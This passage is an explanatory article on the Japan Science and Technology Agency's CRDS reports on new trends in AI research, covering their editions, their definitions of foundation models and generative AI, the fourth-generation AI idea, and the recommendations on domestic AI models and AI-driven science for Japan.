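# The Japan Science and Technology Agency's "New Trends in AI Research" reports

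## The reports, their authors and their editions

The Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS, or JST-CRDS) is a public think tank inside the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). It published the first report in its series 人工知能研究の新潮流 (*New Trends in Artificial Intelligence Research*) in June 2021, followed by *人工知能研究の新潮流２* in 2023 and *人工知能研究の新潮流 2025* in 2025. In these reports, CRDS surveys global trends in AI research and argues for the areas in which Japan should invest.

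### A think tank inside a funding agency

JST answers to Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) and mainly funds academic research. In April 2021 it had 1,257 permanent staff, and its income for that fiscal year was about 106 billion yen. Those figures come from JST-CRDS's *JST/CRDS 発行 俯瞰報告書と最近の話題* (2021), a set of slides for an advisory council on communications policy. CRDS, founded in July 2003, had 79 permanent staff. It studies science policy and research trends and proposes what the state should support.

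Its readers are mostly in government and research. JST-CRDS's *俯瞰報告書2026 システム・情報科学技術分野について* (2026), slides for a MEXT committee, lists them as the Cabinet Office's science council, the ministries, funding agencies, JST's own grant programmes, universities and industry. A ministry sometimes sees a report before it is finished. JST-CRDS's *AI for Science の動向 2026* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific research, went to the same MEXT committee as an uncorrected draft on 14 January 2026. The final text, JST-CRDS's *Trends in AI for Science 2026* (2026), came out in February.

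The series reuses material from two other kinds of CRDS document. Overview reports (俯瞰報告書) each survey a whole field, such as information science, and appear about every two years. Strategic proposals (戦略プロポーザル) each recommend one research programme. In the 2025 edition, CRDS describes the *New Trends* reports as a summary of both.

None of these documents is binding. JST-CRDS's *第4世代AIの研究開発*, the proposal on "fourth-generation AI", explains that CRDS distributes such proposals to policymakers and researchers in the hope that the government will use them. A proposal leads to funding only if MEXT adopts something like it as a "strategic objective", and JST's programmes then invite researchers to apply. MEXT did this with trustworthy AI in March 2020, and CRDS matches that objective's three targets to three of its own proposals. Rules for companies come from other sources, such as Japan's law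 on promoting AI research and use, which CRDS lists in its 2026 slides among the policy developments it tracks.

CRDS calls its standpoint neutral. It is also part of the agency that hands out the grants when the ministry takes up an idea, and it picks its themes with national advantage in view. The method, which CRDS sets out in an appendix to the 2023 edition, goes roughly like this. Staff gather candidate technologies from academic societies, market research and interviews with experts. They group these into research areas and keep the ones that score well on three tests: how fast the technology is emerging, how well it fits what society and the government want, and how much it could change daily life or industry. Then comes a second filter, which asks whether Japan in particular should pay for the work. CRDS accepts four grounds:

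- Japan already has a strong technology to build on.
- Japan already has a strong industry to build on.
- Japan faces a social problem earlier than other countries and can learn to solve it first.
- The technology underpins society, so the country has to have it at home.

A fast-moving field can still fail this second filter if Japan's position in it makes public investment hard to justify. Across information science, CRDS had 21 priority themes in December 2021 and ten in May 2026. By 2026 it had also reworded the fourth ground, which now refers to technologies that matter for economic security. So when CRDS ranks a research direction near the top in a report, it is judging Japan's prospects as well as the science.

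### The authors

The reports appear under CRDS's name, but each has a list of authors at the back. Yasunori Kimura, a principal fellow, had overall responsibility for both the 2023 and the 2025 editions, and Toshikazu Fukushima, a fellow in the unit for systems and information science, led the team. The 2023 edition lists eight people. The 2025 edition lists the same eight, two of them for only part of the work, and three new people.

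Fukushima led the teams behind five of the six strategic proposals that the 2025 edition condenses. In the autumn of 2020, about nine months before the first edition, Fukushima (福島) was already presenting AI research as "two trends" in a public online seminar, *次世代AI研究開発の2つの潮流* (2020), and asking where Japan stood in an age of two AI powers, the United States and China. It makes sense to read the editions as one small group's view of the field, revised every two years or so, and to expect more continuity between them than between three separately commissioned reports.

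The group consults widely. The 2023 edition names fifteen experts whom the group interviewed, all at universities or public research institutes. Advisers to the older proposals included engineers from companies such as Denso and Preferred Networks. The fifteen include nobody from a company building large language models, which is a little odd for a report about the impact of such models.

### Three editions

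The first edition, published in June 2021, had the subtitle "Japan's winning strategies" (日本の勝ち筋). CRDS later described it as a report of the same standing as its successors, and it drew on three strategic proposals and the 2021 overview report. The subtitle's phrase appears again in JST-CRDS's slides of December 2021, above a comparison of the United States, China, Europe and Japan. JST-CRDS argues there that the United States and China dominate existing AI, but that two newer lines of research give Japan a chance to get ahead.

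CRDS published the second edition, subtitled "Impacts of foundation models and generative AI", in July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CRDS says the 2021 report needed an update because foundation models and generative AI had since broken through, their effects were being felt in society, and governments were discussing how to respond.

This edition has two parts of very unequal length. The first, on research trends and strategy, fills 53 pages and condenses five strategic proposals:

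- information science to support decisions and consensus-building in a complex society (March 2018);
- a new software engineering for the safety and reliability of AI systems (December 2018);
- fourth-generation AI (March 2020);
- AI and science (August 2021);
- new ways of forming trust in a digital society (September 2022).

The second part takes up almost 200 pages and surveys thirteen research areas. Nine are within AI: perception and motion, language and knowledge, agents, AI software engineering, human–AI collaboration and decision support, data-driven problem solving, computational neuroscience, cognitive developmental robotics (which uses robots to model how intelligence develops), and AI in society. The other four are related fields: causal inference, the mathematics of decisions and optimisation, computing architecture, and trust in society. CRDS describes recent trends, notable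 technologies and open problems across the thirteen areas, and compares countries.

CRDS says it reprinted most of that second part from its overview report of March 2023 and added recent developments. The opening of the overview's AI chapter, JST-CRDS's *人工知能・ビッグデータ*, matches the opening of the 2023 edition almost word for word. CRDS did the main work on the overview between March 2022 and February 2023, and ChatGPT came out about three quarters of the way through. Readers who want to know what CRDS thought of generative AI will probably learn more from the 53 pages of strategy than from the survey.

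The third edition followed in March 2025, with a word added to its subtitle, which became "Impacts and issues of foundation models and generative AI". CRDS justifies the new edition by the rapid growth of the technology and its use since 2022, accompanied by a burst of international policymaking. The two-part structure and the thirteen areas are unchanged. The strategy part draws on one more proposal, on next-generation AI models (March 2024). The survey part is based on an overview report of September 2024, which CRDS notes in an appendix was nearly the same as the 2023 one, with a few corrections. Much of the survey text in the 2025 edition is therefore an updated version of work done in 2022.

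| | 2021 edition | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2021 | July 2023 | March 2025 |
| Report number | CRDS-FY2021-RR-01 | CRDS-FY2023-RR-02 | CRDS-FY2024-RR-07 |
| Subtitle | Japan's winning strategies | Impacts of foundation models and generative AI | Impacts and issues of foundation models and generative AI |
| Strategic proposals behind it | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Overview report behind it | 2021 | March 2023 | September 2024 |

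The 2025 edition appears to be the latest in the series. CRDS has continued to survey AI since then, in its 2026 overview report and in the separate report on AI for science.

### "Foundation model" and "generative AI"

Both terms appear in the subtitle of the last two editions, and CRDS treats them differently. For "foundation model" it uses a definition from the Stanford research centre that coined the term: a model "trained on large and varied data and adaptable to varied downstream tasks". A downstream task is whatever someone later wants the model to do, such as translating a letter or describing a photograph. Earlier AI systems needed new training data for each task.

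According to CRDS in the 2023 edition, self-supervised learning made models of this size possible. Under the older method, supervised learning, people had to supply the right answer for each training example, and that labour limited how large a model could get. In self-supervised learning on text, the training software hides part of a passage and the model predicts the missing part, so the hidden words themselves serve as the answer. OpenAI's GPT models use a variant in which the model predicts the next word. Because nobody has to label the training data, it can be enormous.

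The definition is broad. CRDS's 2023 table of examples starts with Google's BERT of 2018, which has 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and includes the Chinese model WuDao 2.0, which has 1.75 trillion, about five thousand times as many. The table also includes image generators.

CRDS has more difficulty defining "generative AI". It starts from the distinction in machine learning between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model assigns data to a class, such as deciding whether a picture shows a cat, and ignores how the data came about. A generative model represents the process that produced the data, so it can produce more of it. CRDS notes in a footnote that people use the term "generative AI" without a clear definition, so it does not simply mean AI with a generative model. CRDS identifies two ambiguities.

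One ambiguity is whether "generative" describes the model or the task. These differ because a generative model can also do discriminative work, such as identifying which of your emails are spam. The other ambiguity concerns the input. Some people mean only systems like ChatGPT, which mainly take a written instruction, or prompt. Others would include systems that generate something from numerical settings.

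CRDS avoids the problem by narrowing its subject to "interactive generative AI" (対話型生成AI), meaning AI that responds to instructions in ordinary language. It suggests "Text-to-X Generator" as another possible name, since the response may be text, an image, sound or movement. Such systems run on foundation models, but not every foundation model is interactive generative AI. BERT, for example, is on CRDS's list but is not a chatbot.

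The footnote is still there two years later, nearly word for word, so CRDS evidently did not think usage had settled. But in the 2025 edition CRDS added a working rule that "foundation model" mainly means the very large Transformer-type models now in general use (the Transformer is the network design behind nearly all language models), while "generative AI" is its term when discussing what those models do. This use of "foundation model" is narrower than the Stanford definition, which mentions no particular design.

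### From two trends to three

CRDS derives its "trends" from a timeline of AI since the 1950s, which is divided into three bands covering advances in theory, advances in application, and the relation of AI to society. The theory band is the oldest. The social band became prominent only with the boom that deep learning set off, once AI products were widely used and people had begun to worry about harm.

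In 2023 CRDS identified two research trends in this picture. "Fourth-generation AI", which came from the theory band, is the search for a design that would overcome the weaknesses of deep learning. "Trustworthy AI", which came from the other two bands, is research that aims at qualities such as safety and fairness rather than higher accuracy. These are the official English names, from the summary of JST-CRDS's *New Trends in Artificial Intelligence Research (2)* (2023). CRDS also included "AI- and data-driven science", but as something the two trends were bringing about rather than as a third trend.

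The 2025 edition has three trends, under new names:

- **Development of the basic principles of AI.** This replaces fourth-generation AI, and CRDS now calls the goal a "next-generation AI model". The old name stood for one particular solution, the union of pattern processing with symbolic reasoning. The new one leaves the solution open and makes room for research into why foundation models work as well as they do.
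- **Dealing with AI risk.** "Trustworthy AI" survives as the name for the research that responds to the risk. CRDS explains the change of heading by a change in the debate: generative AI had made misuse so much easier that people were talking less about ethical principles and more about threats.
- **AI × 〇〇.** The circles are the Japanese way of leaving a blank, so this reads as "AI times whatever you like". It covers the use of AI to change how other fields work, and science is the example CRDS cares about most.

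CRDS added the third trend because the first two concern AI's own development, and AI had since become a general-purpose technology used almost everywhere. The third trend was not entirely new, since CRDS had already used three headings when it discussed opportunities for Japan in 2023, and the third was AI-driven science. CRDS also kept the same thirteen research areas but regrouped them. For example, data-driven problem solving was listed with trustworthy AI in 2023 and moved to the new trend in 2025.

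CRDS made larger changes after the 2025 edition. Its 2026 overview kept the three AI trends, renaming the last "AI transformation", but cut the nine AI research areas to six. Perception and language no longer have separate entries. The chapter on AI models in JST-CRDS's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 システム・情報科学技術分野* (2026) attributes this to research on the different parts of intelligence merging on top of foundation models. Neuroscience and developmental robotics now share an entry on understanding human intelligence. The trends CRDS names for information science as a whole have also shifted to AI. They used to be trends such as digitisation and automation. JST-CRDS's slides of May 2026 list three, all about AI: systems that are more autonomous, physical and general; the transformation of intellectual work, with the risks it brings; and the computing infrastructure that AI needs.

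## What the reports said AI could and could not do

CRDS sorts AI into generations by the method behind it. The scheme comes from the strategic proposal of March 2020. In the proposal's English summary, JST's *Research and Development on the Fourth Generation of AI* (2020), CRDS compares the first generation to toys. By the 2025 edition the scheme had five steps:

| Generation | Period | Method | Examples |
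|---|---|---|---|
| First | Late 1950s to 1960s | Search through possible steps | Toy problems |
| Second | 1980s | Dictionaries and rules that people write by hand | Expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's judgement), fingerprint recognition |
| Third | 2000 to about 2020 | Machine learning, above all deep learning | Image recognition, machine translation, the Go program AlphaGo |
| 3.5th | 2020s | Deep learning on a vastly larger scale | Foundation models such as GPT-3 |
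| Fourth | Still to come | Pattern processing and symbolic reasoning under one principle | None yet |

In the 2025 edition, JST-CRDS counts the 2020s as a new AI boom but not a new generation of AI. It treats foundation models as half a generation's advance because they have the same basic design as earlier deep learning.

The fourth generation is meant to join two lines of research that developed separately. The first two generations worked with symbols, meaning words, rules and logical statements, while neural networks were good at recognising patterns in images and sound. Engineers have often connected the two, for example by passing an image recogniser's output to a program that follows rules. CRDS calls this a "loose combination" and says it never removed the weaknesses of either approach. CRDS wants a single mechanism that does both jobs.

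### Three faults of deep learning

The argument for a fourth generation starts from three faults in the third. CRDS had already listed them in JST's *深層学習と知識・記号推論の融合によるAI基盤技術の発展* (2020), the report of a workshop held in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. At the time, the best-known AI systems were image recognisers and programs that played Go and poker.

One fault is that training takes a lot of data and computing. In the 2023 edition, JST-CRDS says training sets for image recognition had reached on the order of 100 million images, and researchers were also improving accuracy by making networks deeper and more complicated, which takes more computing.

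Another weakness is extrapolation. A learned model gives sensible results when a new case falls between its training examples (interpolation), but it can be wildly wrong when the case lies beyond them. Such cases keep arising in the real world, and a system of this kind can't improvise to handle them.

The last fault is that deep learning handles patterns well but not meaning or explanation. A network stores what it has learned as a huge set of numbers, which people can't read as reasons. CRDS's main evidence is a reading comprehension test on which AI systems overtook people in 2018. Later analysis found that the systems relied on statistical regularities in the questions and kept answering in the same way when the text made no sense. On questions researchers had chosen because they require understanding, the systems still scored far below people.

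### Why foundation models eased the faults without curing them

CRDS was plainly impressed by foundation models. It reports in the 2023 edition that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could pass the US medical licensing exam and score in the top 10% on the bar exam. Its doubts come from how the systems work. The network assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A mechanism called attention lets the network draw on the relevant parts of a long passage. CRDS mentions in a footnote that some people compare this process to an advanced autocomplete.

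Why would autocomplete pass a bar exam? CRDS points to scale. Under the *scaling laws* that OpenAI researchers described in 2020, a model's prediction error falls as a power of three quantities: the computing used in training, the amount of data and the size of the model. If the other two are not holding the model back, the relation for any one quantity *x* looks like this:

error ≈ (*c* / *x*)^α

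Here *c* and α are constants that researchers measure. If α were 0.1, multiplying *x* by ten would cut the error by about a fifth, and cutting the remaining error by another fifth would take another factor of ten. Progress is predictable but increasingly expensive, which explains both the race to build larger models and CRDS's worry about cost.

The 2023 edition also covers *emergent abilities*, sudden jumps in performance once a model passes a certain size. CRDS adds in a footnote that the jumps may depend on the choice of measure, and that researchers were still debating this in June 2023. A measure can make steady improvement look sudden if it gives no credit for partly correct answers. For example, if a question requires ten correct digits, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time answers about one question in a thousand correctly. With 90% accuracy per digit, it answers 35%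 of questions correctly, and with 99% accuracy per digit, it answers 90% correctly. By 2025, CRDS covered emergent abilities only in a footnote.

That doubt affects CRDS's own reasoning, because emergent abilities are part of its evidence that foundation models cope better outside the range of their training data. CRDS says the models respond as if they had picked up somewhat abstract relations, and so seem able to make limited inferences. It admits that this is a guess, since nobody knows how the abilities arise. The models also learn mostly from text, so they deal poorly with physical situations.

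The gains on the other two faults were also mixed. Once developers no longer had to label examples by hand, they trained on far more data, which required more computing power. Users could now seek an explanation by asking a model to work step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and see something like its reasoning. CRDS still held that such a model predicts words statistically and does not understand them. It concluded that the models were weak at calculation, predictions from physical laws, and constructing arguments or plans.

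### Two models of human thought

People learn without millions of labelled examples and apply what they learn in new settings, so CRDS looks to human intelligence for ideas. It draws on two models, one roughly of how adults think and one of how infants develop.

The adult model comes from psychology, and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, intuitive and mostly unconscious, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and verbal, and does the planning. In CRDS's version for machines, System 1 goes directly from perception to movement, and System 2 goes through language and knowledge first. Catching a ball would be System 1, and working out a route from a timetable would be System 2.

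On this view, third-generation AI covers System 1 and foundation models cover part of System 2. The idea had support from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who gave a talk at a leading machine-learning conference in 2019 on moving from System 1 to System 2 deep learning.

The infant model comes from robotics and rests on *prediction-error minimisation*. The brain, or a robot's software, keeps an internal model of its body and surroundings and uses it to predict what the senses will report next. It then compares the prediction with the actual signal. There are two ways to shrink the difference:

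- change the internal model, so that the next prediction is better;
- act on the world, so that the signal comes to match the prediction.

A child who reaches for a cup and misses can reduce the error by learning from the miss or by moving the hand again. Researchers in this field hope that this one principle of reducing error will explain perception, movement and language together. CRDS cites a towel-folding robot by Tetsuya Ogata, which used deep learning to predict its own sensations and movements, and robots by Tadahiro Taniguchi that learned concepts of places and words for them by interacting with their surroundings. These robots demonstrated narrow skills, and the results are far from showing that the principle scales up to general intelligence.

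Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo combined parts of both. In its report of a 2020 conference session, JST describes his two-storey design, with an "animal OS" that predicts perceptions below a "language app" that predicts utterances. Both share a model of the world learned from data. The upper storey was to be a BERT-type language model, related to the models behind ChatGPT. So at least one leading supporter of the fourth generation already expected next-word prediction, or something close to it, to perform the functions of System 2.

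### How fusion was supposed to help

Deep learning works from the bottom up, by *induction*, drawing general patterns from many examples. Fourth-generation AI would add *deduction*, which works from the top down by applying known rules to a particular case. CRDS expected this to help with all three faults.

A system that learns addition only from examples needs a great many of them, may fail on numbers longer than any in those examples, and can't show why its answer is right. A system that has the rule for carrying digits needs few or no examples, works on numbers of any length, and can show its steps.

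Addition is an easy case for written rules, though, because its rule is short and complete. Second-generation AI failed because people could not write down enough rules for messier matters, such as what a sentence means. CRDS argued that deep learning had become good at language, so the gap between patterns and symbols was closing and a single system might learn both. That was a reasonable hope in 2020, but CRDS had no working system to show, and in the 2023 edition it acknowledges that the big jump in performance had come from making deep learning models larger.

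### The limits as CRDS saw them in 2025

By 2025 the list of three faults no longer fitted, and JST-CRDS replaced it with five ways in which foundation models fall short of human intelligence:

- They use enormous amounts of data, computing and electricity.
- They are poor at acting in a changing physical world.
- They are poor at strict logic, and they produce fluent falsehoods.
- They are opaque, and nobody can guarantee how they will behave.
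- They have no goals of their own.

CRDS does not treat the lack of goals as a problem to solve, because it is unsure whether AI ought to have any.

The entry on logic fits poorly with other parts of the same edition. Elsewhere, CRDS reports that OpenAI's o1, a model built for stronger reasoning, reached PhD level on science problems and did as well as the top 500 students on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. It also lists o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as attempts to strengthen reasoning. Yet it describes generative AI as predicting continuations without logical inference, and says that System 2 is not yet fully in place. CRDS adds that extra reasoning steps use more computing, so better logic may reduce efficiency.

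CRDS had more evidence on physical action. One of its examples is RT-1, a system from Google and the robotics company Everyday Robots. RT-1 learned from 130,000 episodes recorded on 13 robots over 17 months and could carry out more than 700 tasks. Foundation models had become fairly good at planning the steps of a task, but they were only beginning to adapt to different sites, and engineers still used separate methods to control how hard a robot pushes or grips. As of December 2024, CRDS judged these systems to be at the research and prototype stage.

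CRDS's diagram now reflects a looser idea of the fourth generation. It has a question mark after the name and two circles, one inside the other. The inner circle is the fusion described in 2020, and the outer one includes other routes, such as improved foundation models.

### The brain's 20 watts

Both editions contrast the cost of training AI with the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and JST-CRDS infers that there is room for a very different and more efficient design. The 2023 edition puts a single training run at over 100 million yen, and the 2025 edition puts it at over 10 billion yen. The rise is partly a correction, since a footnote in the 2023 edition already quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying that GPT-4 cost more than 100 million dollars.

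The trouble is that yen measure money and watts measure power, which is the rate of using energy. A fairer comparison would set energy against energy. Over twenty years, a brain uses

20 W × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3.5 million watt-hours, or 3.5 MWh.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimated that training GPT-3 used about 1,287 MWh, roughly the energy that 370 human brains use between birth and the age of twenty. If the training had taken a month, its average power would have been about 1.8 million watts, some 90,000 times the brain's. The ratio for total energy is much smaller because the brain's total covers twenty years rather than a month.

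Even the ratio of 370 is hard to interpret. Developers train a model once and then copy it, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. Divided among a million users, GPT-3's training energy comes to about 1.3 kWh each, against 3,500 kWh for one brain. The brain's figure also leaves out the body it needs, which uses several times as much energy, and the long evolution that produced its starting structure. GPT-3's figure leaves out the energy for answering users, running earlier experiments and making the chips, and GPT-3 is small by later standards.

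CRDS's argument would be stronger if it left out electricity use and relied only on data. CRDS observes that a foundation model learns from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while people learn a language from far less. That suggests a better way of learning exists, but it doesn't follow that a machine built on the same principle would use less power.

### Testing the claim about logic

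CRDS's claim about logic has held up poorly. In July 2024, eight months before the 2025 edition, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs for Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean therefore rejects text that only sounds like mathematics.

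A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest, enough for a gold medal. These models wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

CRDS's claim fairly described the chatbots of mid-2023, but it wrongly attributed their weakness to next-word prediction. Predicting the next line of a proof well may require working out what follows from the earlier lines, and the training task doesn't limit how a network does that. Developers had also moved beyond plain prediction by training models such as o1 to reason at length before answering.

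No theorem that such a model proves will settle whether it understands the proof. CRDS's evidence against understanding came from reading tests. Olympiad problems are no substitute for those tests, and they don't test CRDS's claims about physical action either.

### Is this fourth-generation AI?

A large model that reasons in text and sends its proofs to the proof checker Lean seems close to the fusion CRDS wanted, since the model learns by induction and Lean works purely by deduction. In slides based on the 2020 proposal, JST lists the deductive checking of a learned module among the ways to combine induction and deduction. Using the model with Lean also does some of what fusion was meant to do, since it reaches results that were not in the training data and gives reasons that others can check.

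The counterargument is that Lean is a separate program with human-written rules, which makes the pair look like the loose combination that CRDS had ruled out. The same entry in the slides includes AlphaGo, which CRDS places in the third generation, so being listed there proves little. The pair also doesn't reduce the amount of data and computing needed, and in the 2025 edition CRDS classes both external tools and reasoning models as improvements to existing foundation models.

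The model without the checker may be the better candidate. The olympiad models of 2025 wrote their proofs without Lean, and even where Lean confirms a proof, the model has to find it first. If one network can learn from data to handle images, language and long chains of deduction, it comes closer to "one principle" than a model plus a checker does. It would still miss the 2020 target on efficiency, and nobody can yet say what the principle is. Under the wider 2025 definition, which includes improved foundation models, it has a strong case for meeting the criterion on logic but a weak one on resources.

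CRDS had assumed that better reasoning would need a new architecture, which would also make AI cheaper to train. Reasoning improved, but training did not become cheaper.

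## What the reports recommended for Japan, and what followed

The cost of training is a bigger problem for Japan than for the United States. When JST/CRDS's *人工知能研究の新潮流2* (2023) came out, Japanese developers mostly used large models through an API, which let their software send requests to a model on its owner's computers, and nearly all the owners were American. CRDS saw this reliance as a danger, and its advice to the government begins with that concern.

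### The case against depending on foreign models

The argument has four steps:

1. The United States and China lead AI development, and Japan will find it hard to break in.
2. AI affects how well a country's industry and science compete, and it matters for economic security.
3. A country that gets all its AI from abroad therefore takes a serious risk.
4. So Japan should look for areas where it can gain an advantage, and invest in them.

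CRDS lists four risks of complete dependence:

- **Economic security.** Productivity across Japanese industry would rest on another country's systems.
- **Scientific competitiveness.** Japanese scientists would rely on other countries for a basic research tool.
- **Basic AI research.** Researchers who can only send requests to a model can't properly study how it works.
- **Cultural judgement.** Developers' choices of training data, and of which answers count as good, reflect their country's values. A country that imports its models leaves those choices to others.

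Step 3 is hard to dispute because it only concerns getting *all* AI from abroad, but step 4 doesn't follow from it. If Japan came to lead the world in robots that learn the way infants do, its offices might still run on OpenAI's models, and most of the four risks would remain. To reduce them, Japan needs a usable model of its own, even if it is only second-best.

CRDS also recommends that Japan develop and maintain some kind of domestic foundation model as a safeguard, in addition to pursuing a field where Japan might win.

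Open models, which anyone can download, weaken the case for domestic models as insurance. A Japanese laboratory can run Meta's Llama on its own computers, examine it and retrain it, and Meta can't switch it off. That deals with much of the research handicap and some of the security risk, but it does less about cultural judgement, since Meta chose the original training data. Open models also make it less clear what counts as "domestic". In its March 2024 proposal, JST says the spread of open models like Llama helps explain why so many Japanese companies entered the field in 2023.

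CRDS also reports an objection to its own advice: if Japan works on improving foundation models, it will be following the large US companies, with no clear source of competitive strength. CRDS mostly accepts this. It says that catching up with the models behind ChatGPT would be difficult, and that a single Japanese company or institute could hardly train models on that scale. It answers that institutions should pool their efforts and that Japan should also pursue different ideas about AI, including the fourth-generation research described earlier. CRDS argues that Japan has a chance to get ahead if the field of competition changes.

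That is far from certain. A new design might help newcomers, but American companies could adopt it too, and they have more computers and staff to develop it.

By 2025, catching up looked less hopeless. JST-CRDS notes that other developers had shown they could match at least GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Just before the edition went to press, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that CRDS describes as level with OpenAI's o1 at lower cost. R1 supports the argument for building a domestic model, because it shows that a follower can catch up, but also the argument against, because a country that can download such a model has less need to build its own.

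### Where CRDS thought Japan was strong

In the 2023 edition, JST/CRDS graded five countries and regions in nine research areas. In each pair of letters below, the first is the grade for basic research and the second is the grade for applied research. The letters A to D stand for CRDS's four symbols.

| Research area | Japan | United States | Europe | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
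| Perception and motion | B / B | A / A | B / B | B / A | C / C |
| Language and knowledge | B / B | A / A | B / B | A / A | C / B |
| Agents | B / B | A / A | A / B | B / B | C / C |
| AI software engineering | B / B | B / B | B / B | B / B | D / D |
| Human–AI collaboration and decision support | B / B | A / A | A / A | A / C | C / C |
| Data-driven problem solving | B / B | A / A | B / B | B / A | C / B |
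| Computational neuroscience | A / B | A / A | A / A | A / B | B / B |
| Cognitive developmental robotics | B / B | C / C | B / B | C / C | C / C |
| AI in society | A / B | A / A | A / A | C / C | C / C |

These grades are CRDS's relative judgements, not measurements. CRDS compares countries within each area and warns readers not to compare or add up one country's grades across areas.

Japan is ahead of the United States only in cognitive developmental robotics, a field that Japanese researchers started. Europe has the same grades as Japan there, although CRDS judged that Japan was improving and Europe was steady. CRDS also presents AI software engineering, meaning methods for building and assuring systems that learn their behaviour from data, as a special Japanese strength. That is an odd choice, since Japan is only level with the United States, Europe and China there. CRDS bases its case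 partly on Japanese industry's tradition of quality and on Japan's early start, as the government's 2019 AI strategy had already adopted the goal of "Trusted Quality AI". Japan is behind the United States in perception and language, the two areas closest to foundation models.

In the 2025 edition, JST-CRDS summarises its counts of research papers. In AI software engineering, Japan ranked ninth by share of papers but fourth by number of researchers in the top 100 on a citation index. In developmental robotics, four of the ten institutions with the most papers were Japanese, more than from any other country, but Europe as a whole produced around 30% of the papers.

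CRDS also says the robotics field is still small. A country can lead a small field because it is good at it or because its rivals have invested elsewhere, and the grades don't show which reason applies.

In March 2025 CRDS reprinted the table with every grade unchanged, so it can't show whether Japan gained or lost ground after ChatGPT.

### Eight tasks and three measures

CRDS drew a map of the work that foundation models call for. Practical work is on the left and academic work on the right, with shared foundations at the bottom and particular uses at the top. The map has eight tasks:

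- building foundation models, including the computers and data they need;
- running and updating them in a way that people can trust and someone can pay for;
- adding outside tools for things the models do badly, such as calculation or finding recent information;
- developing applications on existing models through APIs;
- making models for particular fields, such as medicine or materials;
- aligning AI with human values, which CRDS widened in 2025 to research on AI risks;
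- handling problems that arise in use, such as copyright and telling AI output from human work;
- research on the next generation of AI models.

Based on this map, CRDS recommended that the government promote the use of generative AI, fund basic research on the next generation, and build and run the models that support both.

CRDS expects the measures to reinforce one another. Wider use brings economic benefits soonest, which strengthens the case for long-term research. Work on supporting models begins with computers and data, then gradually specialises in whatever Japan turns out to do well. CRDS doesn't expect this work alone to let Japan overtake the American companies.

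The weakest connection is between use and research. In the short run, promoting use makes Japan more dependent on foreign models, because those are the leading ones. A company that does well with an imported model may decide that Japan needs its own, or it may see no reason to change.

Even promoting use was hard. In the 2025 edition, CRDS cites a 2024 government white paper reporting that 9.1% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. About 43% of Japanese companies planned to use it actively or in selected areas, against 79% of American ones. Yet in June 2023, Japan ranked third in the world for visits to OpenAI's website. CRDS suggests that use may vary widely between people in Japan, with many heavy users despite the low overall rate.

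### What a domestic model should look like

Japan already had several language models when the 2023 edition appeared. LINE, the messaging company, had started work in 2020 and reached 82 billion parameters. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology had a model with 40 billion. To make such models worth having alongside foreign ones, JST/CRDS proposes five design requirements:

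- **Transparency.** Researchers need to know what data, model design and algorithms the developers used.
- **Data.** The developers should control the type and quality of the training data. Foreign models had seen relatively little Japanese, and CRDS hoped that better data would reduce false statements and allow smaller models.
- **Trust.** The operators should run the model fairly, without favouring an ideology, and outsiders should be able to check it.
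- **Connections.** Users should be able to combine the model with smaller models and plug-ins, or replace it with another.
- **A business model.** Somebody has to keep paying for computers and updates. A commercial service and a model for research will probably need different arrangements.

The requirement about trust conflicts a little with the worry about cultural judgement. CRDS wants decisions about values to be made in Japan, but it also wants a model that doesn't favour any particular set of ideas. Because people in Japan disagree about values too, building the model there doesn't settle who in the country makes those decisions. Publishing the training data and letting outsiders test the model would at least make the decisions visible.

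### Science as the third opportunity

Besides fourth-generation AI and trustworthy AI, CRDS saw an opportunity in AI-driven science. Its August 2021 proposal describes research as a cycle in which scientists form a hypothesis, derive predictions from it, run an experiment, and use the result to revise what they know.

People slow this cycle down because they can consider only a small share of the possible hypotheses, overlook others because of their biases, and do many experiments by hand. If AI generates thousands of hypotheses but laboratories can test only ten a week, discovery doesn't speed up very much. CRDS therefore wants robots to run the experiments and a shared system to connect both halves of the cycle.

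In the 2023 edition it sets out five levels of automation:

| Level | What the computer does | Who sets the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulates a model that people give it | People, directly |
| 2 | Finds patterns in data that people give it | People, directly |
| 3 | Searches for hypotheses where all the relevant information is available | People, directly |
| 4 | Does the same with missing data and unknown variables | People, directly |
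| 5 | Also looks for suitable goals and proposes them | People, indirectly |

At level 5, people would still decide what makes a goal good. CRDS also raises a problem that automation won't solve. An AI might find a pattern with too many variables for anyone to understand, and researchers disagree about whether such a finding should count as science.

CRDS bases its hopes for Japan partly on the Nobel Turing Challenge, which Hiroaki Kitano proposed in 2016. The challenge is to build, by 2050, an AI system that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine. JST was already funding related projects, including one on robotic biology under Koichi Takahashi and one on AI robots for science under Kanako Harada. But Britain's Alan Turing Institute had started its own project on the challenge in January 2021, and CRDS grades Japan below the United States in data-driven problem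 solving, which includes this work. The case for investing rests more on science's importance to everything else than on any lead Japan already has.

In the 2025 edition, JST-CRDS says foundation models let automated laboratories draw on knowledge written in ordinary language. Next-generation AI, with better logic and better control of physical actions, would improve the laboratories' hypotheses and robots.

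### The proposal of March 2024

Eight months after the second edition, JST published a strategic proposal on next-generation AI models, for which CRDS had interviewed more than 50 experts. It sets out four policies:

- **Look beyond the model.** Progress in AI includes its relations with people, with other AI systems and with society.
- **Try several approaches.** Researchers should follow different routes but share what they learn.
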